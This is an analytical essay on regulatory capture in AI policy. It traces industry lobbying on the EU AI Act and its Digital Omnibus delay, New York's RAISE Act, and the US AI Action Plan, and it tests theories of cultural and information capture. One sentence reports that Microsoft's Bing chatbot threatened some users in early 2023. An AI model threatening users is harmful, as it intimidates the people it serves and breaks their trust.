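To tell whether a lobbyist helped legislators or changed what they wanted, one would first check how they voted and what they said before the lobbyist contacted them. If they had long supported the policy, the lobbyist probably only saved them work. It would also help to know whether they edited the draft, could explain what it did, and consulted people who opposed it. Sonnenberg's reliance on a witness whose employer he did not know looks worse by this standard than Harbour's copying, since Harbour said he had consulted extensively.

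Subsidy can still change policy without changing anyone's mind. The law professor Lawrence Lessig objects that moneyed interests subsidise only some of a legislator's aims, according to a summary by Matt Yglesias quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011). For example, a legislator might care equally about AI safety and building data centers, and have time to write two bills on each. A developer then supplies ready-made bills on data centers. If the legislator now introduces five bills on data centers and two on safety, the help has only added to their output. If they introduce five on data centers and none on safety, it has also displaced their safety work, even though their opinions haven't changed.

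Carpenter and Moss's test depends on whether the industry's efforts moved policy away from the public interest, so legislative subsidy could meet it even if nobody changed their mind. If a company's free drafting gets a harmful exemption through a legislature that would otherwise never have got round to it, the public is harmed even when the sponsor sincerely supports the exemption. The best evidence would come from legislatures that hire more staff. If members then copied fewer bills but wrote much the same ones themselves, the companies had mostly saved them time. If the policies disappeared along with the copied text, the companies' drafting had probably affected policy.

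### OpenAI's paper on the AI Act

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper about the draft AI Act. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in TIME the following June, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Some proposals at the time would have treated general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk, which would have imposed strict duties on transparency and human oversight. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways.

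The paper asked officials to scrap an amendment that would have put systems in this category if their output could falsely appear to be authentic and made by a human. OpenAI thought it was enough to label AI-generated content and tell people when they were talking to a machine. It also wanted to exclude minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions that a person would check. Finally, it wanted to be able to make quick safety updates to its systems without a new assessment.

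Perrigo reported that OpenAI had got several of these changes in the "final text", but that was the position Parliament adopted in June 2023, before negotiations with the Council. The Act as adopted in 2024 was also close to what OpenAI had wanted on the main points:

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | No default high-risk label, but separate duties for general-purpose models, including tests and incident reports for the most capable |
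| Drop the amendment on output that seems human-made | Not in the Act, which relies on labelling and disclosure |
| Exclude minor uses in hiring and education | Listed systems escape the high-risk duties if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work, unless they profile people |

This is a match in substance, not in wording. A text comparison might well have missed it, because OpenAI's clearest request was for a deletion, which leaves no words to match. Hildén's comparison had the same limitation, since it left out everything that Parliament had removed. Researchers can better study requests to delete text by checking which ones officials granted and which they refused.

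It is much less certain that OpenAI caused these changes. Microsoft and Google had argued for similar ones, and OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its input. The starting point for comparison also matters. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special duties for general-purpose models, so the final Act was stricter on OpenAI than the first draft, but less strict than some of the amendments in between.

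### New York copies California

The clearest recent case of one AI law copying another was the work of a governor. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In September, California enacted SB 53, which also requires published plans and incident reports but doesn't include that ban.

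In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), people who had seen the document described the new text as nearly verbatim SB 53. The American Prospect reports that the new text also cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for any violation, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

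The legislature did not accept all of this. City & State (2025) reports that legislative leaders strengthened the governor's proposal before she signed the bill on 19 December, although the two sides had agreed to rewrite the law the next year, largely to match California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes in an update that the amending bill followed in January. According to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The law still differs from California's in some ways. For example, developers will have to report critical incidents to New York within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

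A researcher therefore has to choose the right version of the bill. The one Hochul signed in December was still largely the legislature's own, and most of the Californian wording was added by the amendments in March. Unnamed readers used "nearly verbatim" to describe her first proposal, so the phrase can't be taken as an exact description of the final law. But both statutes are public, and anyone could calculate how much of one appears in the other.

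It is harder to establish who asked for the rewrite, though the industry certainly wanted changes. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reports that Hochul's version removed key provisions that technology companies had opposed. The American Prospect adds that a representative of Tech:NYC, the local industry association, had said the association wanted the bill to look more like California's. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, had both recently held fundraisers for Hochul. On the day she signed, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

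But Hochul seems to have gone further than Tech:NYC asked. According to sources quoted in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, the association had told lawmakers it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording, and she ignored this preference in her proposal. If the association had written the text, it would presumably have kept the parts it liked. Hochul may have listened to other companies, or wanted a law that was hard to attack while President Trump was trying to stop states from regulating AI. The evidence supports the view that industry pressed her to weaken the bill, but not that it wrote the replacement.

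California legislators had debated and voted on SB 53 in public, where its opponents could object, so reusing its text is different from using text that a company hands over in private. Using the same wording also lets a developer that works in both states follow one set of procedures.

A statute can still carry an industry's influence from one state to another. San Francisco Public Press reports that SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, softened it after technology lobbyists complained about early drafts. A researcher who compared only the two laws would trace New York's text to California's legislature and not learn of those complaints. To find them, the researcher would have to compare each change in SB 53's drafts with the lobbyists' letters. Companies can also campaign for a governor to copy whichever existing statute is weakest.

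### Shared sources, hidden drafts and paraphrase

The Commission's proposal produced false matches in Hildén's comparison because both sides had quoted it. AI laws have many such common sources. For example, the EU's AI Act takes much of its definition of an AI system from the OECD. A company paper that used the same definition would match the Act even if the company had not influenced it.

Officials also borrow text because it is good. A definition that courts have already interpreted is usually safer than a new one, and an engineer at an AI company may describe a testing procedure more accurately than a legislator's assistant could. Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun-control advocacy group, told the reporters on the 2019 investigation that model bills are "how all laws are written". That is an exaggeration, but copying clear text does no harm if the policy behind it is sound.

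A low score can also mislead. LobbyPlag had 76 leaked papers, and nobody knows how many others lobbyists sent. If a company emails its wording to one official and never publishes it, there is nothing to compare with the final text. The same problem affects much of the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models, because many of the comments are still private.

Paraphrase can hide copying even when both texts are public. In the 24-word passage, changing every fifth word breaks all 20 sequences, so four new words reduce containment from 1 to 0. Legislators have long done this by hand. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, fondly recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings as a young legislator to "disguise them a little bit" and call them his own. A language model can now reword an entire bill in seconds, and an aide who asks it only for plainer English may hide the copying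 without meaning to. Language models could also create false matches if a lobbyist and an aide asked the same chatbot similar questions and each pasted in its answer.

One response is to compare meaning instead of words. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) used software to find speeches by MEPs that resembled or followed from lobbyists' position papers. This method can detect paraphrases, but it also flags MEPs who merely agree with lobbyists. The researchers had no list of confirmed links between MEPs and lobbyists, so they could check their results only indirectly, against other data.

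Some traces of a text's source survive rewording. A chatbot asked to rephrase an exemption will normally keep an odd threshold, an unusual order of exceptions, or a mistaken cross-reference, and a shared mistake is very hard to explain by agreement on policy. Emails and earlier versions of a file are better evidence still. In March 2017, the office of Robin Vos, speaker of the Wisconsin Assembly, emailed the legislature's lawyers a model bill on campus speech from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked them to have it "drafted as stated". That email would have identified the source even if the lawyers had changed every sentence.

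## Influence through information and shared outlook

An official may write every word of a rule and still have learned from a company what the problem is and which solutions are realistic. Comparing the rule with the company's documents would not reveal this influence, and the official may not be aware of it. Scholars have described two ways it could happen. In cultural capture, officials come to share an industry's view, so they serve the industry while believing they serve the public. In information capture, someone gains control over a decision through the volume, complexity or sourcing of the information officials rely on.

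### Bankers and their regulators

James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, used the idea of cultural capture to explain American financial regulation before the crisis of 2007–2009. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal agency that supervised Citibank proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under federal law, this meant that only South Dakota, where the bank had put its credit card business, could limit them. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Smiley lost. In 2003 the same agency proposed to override more state laws. Most of the individually written comments opposed the plan, but the agency did not change its main position.

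The officials had a respectable argument for this, even though it looks like capture. Credit might cost more if banks had to follow fifty states' rules on fees, and many economists thought that free financial markets served borrowers well. Kwak therefore doubts anyone can show that deregulation as a whole was clearly against the public interest, given what people could have known at the time. He asks why officials so often found the industry's case more convincing than its opponents', and suggests that group identity, status and relationships all played a part.

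People tend to trust members of their own group, even when they were assigned to it at random. In one experiment, Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly assigned platoon more than members of others. Bank regulators had more reason to identify with bankers, because so many people moved between the two jobs. In 2010, a team setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial company. An employee of the bank regulator who was also there said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive who had mistaken the employee for a member of the team.

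People also defer to those with high status, even on subjects where the status is irrelevant. Kwak cites a culture in which great turtle hunters have more influence than others in discussions of public affairs. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel prizewinners supported modern finance. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a new theory that famous economists recommended.

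Relationships matter because people find it harder to harm those they meet regularly. After a friendly meeting at the Treasury, the blogger Steve Waldman wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little", though the only material benefit guests received was cookies. Banks had the resources for many more such meetings than consumer groups did. In 2011 the head of the agency that regulates derivatives estimated that over 90 per cent of its 475 meetings in the previous five months had been with large institutions or corporations.

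Kwak expects these pressures to matter most where officials resemble the industry's staff, admire its purpose, know its people socially and face technical questions whose effects are unclear. AI governance fits this description well. Testers at a government institute may have studied with the developers' researchers and may regard them as the people who best understand the subject. But officials can also identify with a cause. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the EPA, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment. Critics sometimes accuse the agency of being captured by environmental groups. Someone who joins an AI institute because they fear a catastrophe may likewise trust campaigners and funders who share that fear more readily than they trust a company or a civil rights group.

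The experiments Kwak cites show that identity, status and relationships influence people, often in simple games for small stakes, but not that the influence is strong enough to decide a policy. He accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that it was, because a belief always has several possible explanations. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a blog post about the chapter, he wrote that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". Presidents from Ronald Reagan onward had appointed officials who favoured deregulation long before they reached Washington.

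### More than anyone can read

Wendy Wagner, who later led the count of the EPA's contacts with industry, described a kind of influence that works even on unsympathetic officials in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). She points out that American agencies must consider all the comments they receive, while the law hardly limits how long or technical these may be. Companies that may later go to court also have a reason to put every possible objection on record. As a result, officials receive a stream of letters, calls, memos, formal comments and petitions that they are not allowed to ignore.

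In Wagner's account, a participant in rulemaking can win by exhausting its opponents, without persuading them. Suppose a company submits 6,000 pages about a draft rule. At 30 pages an hour, reading them takes 200 hours, or five working weeks. The company's law firm can spare that time, and the agency may be able to divide the work among ten people. A campaign group with one specialist would lose her for more than a month, so it might stop following the rule, and then nobody outside the agency would check the company's claims.

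Wagner thinks participants can overwhelm an agency with information even if none of them is trying to manipulate the process, since thorough lawyers will produce as much paper as devious ones. An agency can also overwhelm the public, for instance by justifying a rule at such length that few outsiders can check the reasoning.

Both theories are hard to investigate because the officials may be sincere, and there may be no gift, threat, job offer or secret draft to find. Even their private emails might contain only honest reasons for the decision, some of which came from the industry.

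### Does capture require a plan?

Carpenter and Moss consider cultural capture increasingly relevant, but hold it to the same standard as other kinds of capture. A change in the climate of opinion counts only if it harmed the public and resulted from firms' deliberate efforts to shape opinion for their own benefit. They expect firms to use cultural capture more to weaken rules than to create barriers to entry, because nearly all companies can unite behind a message of lower costs, while a barrier helps some and hurts others.

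Philip Morris's "sound science" campaign clearly meets the requirement of intent, because the company's own files show what the campaign was for. An AI developer that paid for fellowships to make officials more sympathetic would also meet it. But if a developer published excellent research and held conferences mainly to recruit staff, and gained officials' admiration as a side effect, Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture. They also would not use the word for a flood of documents that nobody intended to be overwhelming.

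This seems right as a matter of language, because an accusation of capture implies that somebody did something. But the public may lose just as much if there was no plan. In that case nobody is to blame, yet the agency still needs better sources of advice.

The requirement to show harm is a bigger obstacle. Cultural capture is most plausible on questions where both sides have a reasonable case, which is also where harm is hardest to prove. Kwak notes that even the financial crisis is not conclusive proof of it, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. By the time the harm is clear, if it ever is, it may be too late to prevent. Evidence of intent may also be scattered among dozens of companies and think tanks over twenty years. A failure to prove cultural capture under Carpenter and Moss's test is therefore only weak evidence that it did not happen.

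### When officials depend on what companies know

Nolan McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, offers a more innocent explanation for rules that suit an industry. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, summarises his chapter in their book. He argues that officials in a complex field need specialised information that only companies have, so they may write rules that favour the industry even when trying to serve the public. Such rules may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

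Suppose a technology brings benefits of 100 but, without rules, does harm of 70. Leaving it unregulated is worth 30 to the public, and banning it is worth nothing. A rule based on the developers' advice costs 5 and cuts the harm to 35, so it is worth 60. Officials who knew as much as the developers could write a rule worth 80. Officials who lack that knowledge choose their best option when they follow the developers' advice, though an observer might attribute the shortfall of 20 to capture.

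McCarty's argument depends on how much officials would have to spend to match the developers' knowledge. If they could do it by spending 10 on engineers and tests, the better rule would be worth 70 after that expense, and relying on the developers would be a mistake. If it cost 25, the better rule would be worth only 55, and officials should take the developers' advice. McCarty recommends that agencies in complex fields give key staff careers and training that depend less on the industry. Moss and Carpenter add that regulation in some complex fields, such as drugs in the United States, produces enough information to overcome the problem.

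In McCarty's later model, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), an agency can learn only by watching how a firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy, the more the outcome favours the firm. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also invests less in regulating itself, because it fears the agency will exploit the results. In AI, a developer that expected officials to turn every internal safety test into a legal duty might run fewer tests. A shared outlook could therefore benefit the public up to a point, by making the developer more willing to tell officials what it knows.

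Tai (2019) argues in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that companies pay to produce information partly because they hope it will influence the rules, so an agency that shuts out their influence may also lose the information. But the companies choose what information to produce. Weber (2012), in *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, uses the term "complexity capture" for the danger regulators face when they rely on industry information in good faith.

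### What 2,664 comments on AI cited

If AI companies were using public comments for information capture, one might expect them to supply regulators with more technical literature than anyone else. Tran and colleagues tested this on 40 federal dockets, the files in which agencies collect comments on a proposed rule or a request for information. All 40 concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The researchers started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals. They also removed near-identical campaign letters, files without readable text and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664 comments.

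A language model then extracted the sources from each comment's links, footnotes and reference lists. When the researchers checked its results against comments they had annotated by hand, they found that it had caught 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on the type, and that about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and other websites, using fixed rules, a second language model and manual checks. Finally, they compared the number of citations in comments of equal length, allowing for differences between dockets and for organisations that had commented more than once.

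A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The other groups compare with businesses as follows:

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times as many | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade bodies and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

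Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade bodies and coalitions cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, so companies may leave some of the legal citation to the associations that represent them.

Tran and colleagues also counted how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 55 per cent of these citations came from just 38 commenters, made up of 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade bodies or coalitions. Universities had produced 40 per cent of the research articles they cited and businesses only 16 per cent, although the researchers write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. However, 64 per cent of businesses' citations of their own research were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed,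 compared with 38 per cent for universities.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with academic papers, but much weaker evidence against Wagner's theory, which is about volume. The researchers compared comments of equal length, which removed the advantage of a company that writes ten times as much as everyone else. They also left out supplementary attachments, where a company might put its longest material, although only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

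Citations are also a poor measure of the information that only a developer has. A company can describe an unpublished test of its own model without citing anything, and the study would record this as a lack of evidence. If the company links to a blog post about the test, the study counts a website but may not attribute it to the company. The researchers acknowledge that they could identify authors' employers more reliably for research articles than for websites, so the study probably undercounts how often businesses cite themselves.

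Tran and colleagues' study also did not cover private meetings and calls, or what officials did with the evidence. Industry's contacts with the EPA about air pollution rules came mostly before the public could comment, and an AI company could likewise give officials its most persuasive figures before anyone else knows a rule is coming. The study's results should make an observer less suspicious of what companies write in public comments, but they provide almost no evidence about private conversations.

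### Asking for more evidence

Companies can also influence policy by arguing about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks. A harm may be hard to measure in a laboratory or may not have happened yet, and developers may keep the relevant facts to themselves. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in early 2023. A government that refuses to require such reports until it has proof of danger may never get that proof.

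Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues see similar language in the AI debate. They print three calls for delay without attribution, and the passages are hard to tell apart. One came from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper opposing climate action, and one from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues also criticise an article by seventeen researchers that called for evidence-based AI policy, for not disclosing the business affiliations of five of them. The article later included a note that several authors had other affiliations, but did not name them.

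The similar wording does not prove much. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that AI models would cause mass casualties. Asking for more evidence was therefore more reasonable for AI, whatever the motive. Casper and colleagues recognise that people who ask for more evidence have different views, and that the seventeen researchers also wanted incident reporting and a registry. Tran and colleagues suggest that businesses' sparse citations conflict with their calls for evidence-based policy, but did not check whether the same companies made those calls.

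A better test of a request for evidence is whether the person making it supports measures that would produce some. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the Californian bill in 2024, saying that AI policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, whose safety plans and incident reports should help the government learn more about the risks, which is what Casper and colleagues want it to do first. A company that demanded proof of harm while opposing a duty to report accidents would be much harder to defend.

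According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge show in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favour AI companies. For instance, a developer might persuade officials that its own tests are the best available measure of danger. Officials might then drop the idea of a binding limit and ask other companies to run the same tests instead.

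But the developer may be right about the tests, and a voluntary standard may be the only kind available to an office without legal powers. A voluntary standard can also prepare the way for law or explain how to comply with it, as the EU's code of practice does. Yew and Judge's concern is most serious if officials had been about to adopt a binding duty, the voluntary standard took its place, and the companies can change or ignore the standard without consequences. If no binding duty was likely, the standard may have provided some oversight where there would have been none.

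### Tracing facts to their source

Researchers can't observe an official's outlook directly, but they can find out where the official's facts came from. They could list the factual claims a decision relied on and trace each to whoever first made the measurement or wrote the definition. They would then check who paid for the work, whether officials could repeat it, and whether an independent source existed at the time.

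Suppose a report on AI risk relies on 50 claims, 40 of which come from developers. For 30 of the 50, only developers had any data. Officials had a choice of sources for the other 20, and chose developers for ten. Developers therefore supplied 80 per cent of all the claims, but only 50 per cent of those where officials had a choice. The first figure shows how much the officials depended on developers, while the second is better evidence of whether they preferred them.

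Most computer science professors have at some point taken money from or worked for a large technology company, according to research cited by Casper and colleagues, so their independence is a matter of degree. An academic test is still a more useful check if the developer did not pay for it and could not stop its publication.

How officials respond to an independent source that contradicts the industry can also be a sign of capture. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, warned the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that deregulation was making the financial system less stable. A vice chair of the Federal Reserve and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and policy did not change. They may have had good reasons to disagree, but a researcher could check whether they had examined the industry's claims as critically as Rajan's.

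Kwak thinks that psychology-style experiments are unlikely to be practical in regulatory policy, but a modest one might be possible. Researchers could show officials the same argument about AI testing, telling some that it came from a leading developer and others that it came from a university or a campaign group. If officials found the argument more convincing when it was attributed to the developer, this would show that the source affected their judgment, though not that it had decided any particular policy. Officials might also have good reason to think the developer is better informed, so the experiment should include arguments about questions on which developers have no special knowledge, such as how much risk the public should accept.

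## Two AI priority shifts tested against every sign

The EU and the United States both relaxed their AI policies in 2025 and 2026, and critics in both places blamed regulatory capture. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or controls part of a medical device. The US government repealed its main order on AI safety, published a plan to lead the world in AI, and then acted against the states' AI laws.

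### A later start for high-risk duties

Under the original Act, providers of high-risk systems would have had to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight from 2 August 2026, or a year later if the system was part of a product already covered by certain EU safety laws. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have made these dates depend on technical standards. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties would have begun six or 12 months, respectively, after the Commission confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Without that confirmation, they would have begun on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

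Parliament and the Council rejected the conditional part and kept only those two final dates. Companies therefore got 16 more months for stand-alone systems and 12 for systems in products, even if the standards are ready sooner. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

In its recitals, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. Both problems were real. The European standards bodies had missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what counts as, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy. An official with no wish to please the industry could have supported a delay for these reasons.

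How much protection the public loses through the delay depends on how well the duties would have worked without standards. If companies working by guesswork had provided 30 per cent of the intended protection, a 16-month delay would lose the public the equivalent of about five months of full protection ($0.3 \times 16 = 4.8$). At 80 per cent, the loss would be almost 13 months. Nobody has measured this percentage, and the Commission did not publish an impact assessment that might have estimated it.

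The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling units of the same type without meeting the duties. A hiring program launched in early 2027 may therefore avoid rules that the original timetable would have imposed, while a competitor launched in 2028 has to comply. This gives established products a small advantage over newcomers, though only until their makers significantly change the design.

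### What companies asked of the EU

The evidence of intent and action is good because the industry openly took credit for its campaign. The trade body DIGITALEUROPE writes in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that it has led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations that June. It wanted the pause partly so that lawmakers could then consider further changes. None of this suggests that its members thought the pause would harm anyone.

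Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares such requests with the Commission's proposals. DIGITALEUROPE and CCIA, another trade body, both wanted the duties to begin at least 12 months after standards or guidance became available. Meta asked the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the Act. The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying had risen by a third in two years, to €151 million. On the other side, more than 130 civil society groups and trade unions called for an end to attempts to reopen the EU's digital laws, according to Transparency International EU's *Call to withdraw European Parliament’s Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*.

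The two campaign groups traced eight changes, of which five concerned data protection and privacy and three concerned the AI Act. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their lobby groups. The exception was probably the change on automated decision-making, where the campaigners thought insurers had been decisive.

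Seven out of eight sounds damning, but a comparison that starts from the changes and then looks for a matching request will find plenty of matches in a well-lobbied field. Suppose that six lobby papers each had a 30 per cent chance of asking for any particular change. The chance that at least one of them asked for it would be

$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 88\%$$

or about seven in eight, even if officials had ignored every paper. Real lobby papers overlap, which would lower this figure.

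For the three AI changes, the final law shows which requests lawmakers granted and which they refused. They agreed to a delay, but not the pause that Meta wanted. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more to developers like Meta, stayed on schedule. DIGITALEUROPE got its full 12 months for stand-alone systems only if the standards were out by early December 2026.

The second request concerned registration. A company that judges its system not to be high-risk, even though the system falls in a listed category, must enter it in a public database. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish compulsory registration, and Dot Europe, a third lobby group, wanted to exempt these systems. The Commission proposed dropping the requirement for them, but Parliament and the Council kept it with a shorter form.

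The third request succeeded. Google and another trade body asked for wider permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The Commission's proposal allowed providers of high-risk systems to do this "to the extent necessary". The final law says "strictly necessary" and adds safeguards, but it also extends the permission to other systems. The permission has an obvious public justification, since it is hard to check whether a hiring program disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to it.

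The mixed results are easier to explain if companies influenced the outcome than if they controlled it. But lawmakers also made changes the Commission had not proposed, such as moving most of the rules for AI in machinery into the separate machinery law. That should please manufacturers more than American software companies. Critics who look only for Big Tech's influence may miss an industry that did better.

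### Meetings, careers and sources in Brussels

Meta met far-right members of the European Parliament 38 times between the 2024 elections and January 2026, compared with once in the previous five-year term, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. Four of these meetings took place in one week of December 2025, and most of their entries mentioned the digital package. Some of the increase may reflect better records, because Parliament extended its disclosure rules in 2023, and some may reflect the seats the far right gained in 2024. Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, says in The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* that companies sought these politicians out largely because the politicians already supported the Commission's plans. That fits Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as help for allies.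 The December meetings came too late to explain the Commission's proposal.

The most awkward career link involves the member leading Parliament's work on the wider Digital Omnibus. Transparency International EU objected that she had worked at Meta and had not declared this as a potential conflict of interest. But the high-risk duties were in the separate AI proposal, so her appointment is weak evidence about their postponement, though it may be serious for data protection.

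On drafting provenance, the Commission's proposal to wait for standards matched what the trade bodies had asked for but didn't use their wording. Waiting was also the obvious remedy for late standards, and Parliament and the Council then removed the proposal.

Officials relied on companies for information. The recitals cite "experience shared by stakeholders" and unspecified data on costs as reasons for weakening the duty to train staff. Companies know best what compliance costs them, but they have reason to overestimate it, and the Commission could have checked their estimates in an impact assessment. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* noted that it was too late for a proper one by the final stage of negotiations. The Commission had skipped this step elsewhere too. The European Ombudsman investigated complaints about three other sets of proposals, including one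 on farm policy, where the Commission had cited urgency. This wider habit is a reason to criticise the Commission, but only slight evidence that AI companies captured it.

The timing is more suspicious. In July 2025 the Commission publicly refused to delay the Act, but in November it proposed a delay. Its defenders can argue that by then the standards were clearly not going to arrive in time. Critics can answer that the standards were already late in July, and that pressure from companies and the Trump administration had grown in the meantime.

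Late standards are also not a fully independent explanation for the delay, because company employees help to write them. Birhane and colleagues cite investigations that found the technology industry had an outsized influence on the EU's standards. If companies had deliberately slowed the work and then used the lack of standards to argue for a delay, the late standards would be part of the capture, not an alternative explanation. Minutes of the drafting committees might show who raised objections and whether these were reasonable. Companies slowing the standards would not explain the missing national authorities, though, since governments were responsible for setting those up.

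### From safety to competitiveness in Washington

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later Trump signed an order telling officials to review the work done under Biden's order and write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. They published the Plan on 23 July. On 11 December he signed an order against state AI laws.

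The official reasons were consistent. The January order promised to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of prosperity, security and human flourishing. The Plan recommended faster permits for data centers, more AI in government and more exports of American technology. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, and called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past AI investigations. But it kept some safety work, including research into how AI systems work and how to evaluate them.

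The December order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found onerous. It also threatened some states' broadband funding. A president can't repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, so Birhane and colleagues overstate its effect when they describe it as banning state regulation of AI.

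Whether the repeal went against the public interest depends on the baseline used. The election result favoured it, but polls showed support for keeping safety rules. No statute required the 2023 order, so repealing it did not defy Congress. A welfare calculation would depend on how much the reported test results helped the government prevent accidents, which is unknown.

The December order is harder to defend as a majority's choice, because in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. The order's supporters can still argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies most, and that AI models, like emails, easily cross state lines.

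### Ten thousand comments and one plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what the Action Plan should contain. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses. These responses make the Plan an unusually good case for comparing what people requested with what the Plan included, although it had no published draft to compare with the final text.

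Companies mostly asked for similar things. According to The Hill, several wanted a clearer federal framework but opposed rules that would slow them down, and OpenAI asked for "freedom to innovate". Tech Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI also wanted federal rules to override state ones. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* reports that OpenAI and Google asked for help against foreign regulation and for freedom to train models on copyrighted work. Many public bodies and nonprofits asked the government to put risk management and human rights first, according to Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*.

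But the companies did not agree on everything. In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) discarded 485 submissions that contained no usable policy advice, closely read 45 and had a language model sort the rest by outlook. Older suppliers of business software tended to stress responsible use of AI, while the leading AI developers, internet platforms and venture capital firms wanted speed. Anthropic was an exception, asking for more safety measures. The study's "civil society" label can mislead, because the group includes trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo.

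IAPP's *AI in every home* compares the Plan with the 755 comments from organisations. The Plan included three common requests: training in AI skills, investment in data centers and energy, and cooperation between government and the private sector. Their inclusion is weak evidence of capture because the requests had broad support. Carnegie Mellon University, Amazon and Google all wanted more AI education, for example. But the Plan went further on permits for data centers than the commenters had suggested, partly by cutting environmental rules.

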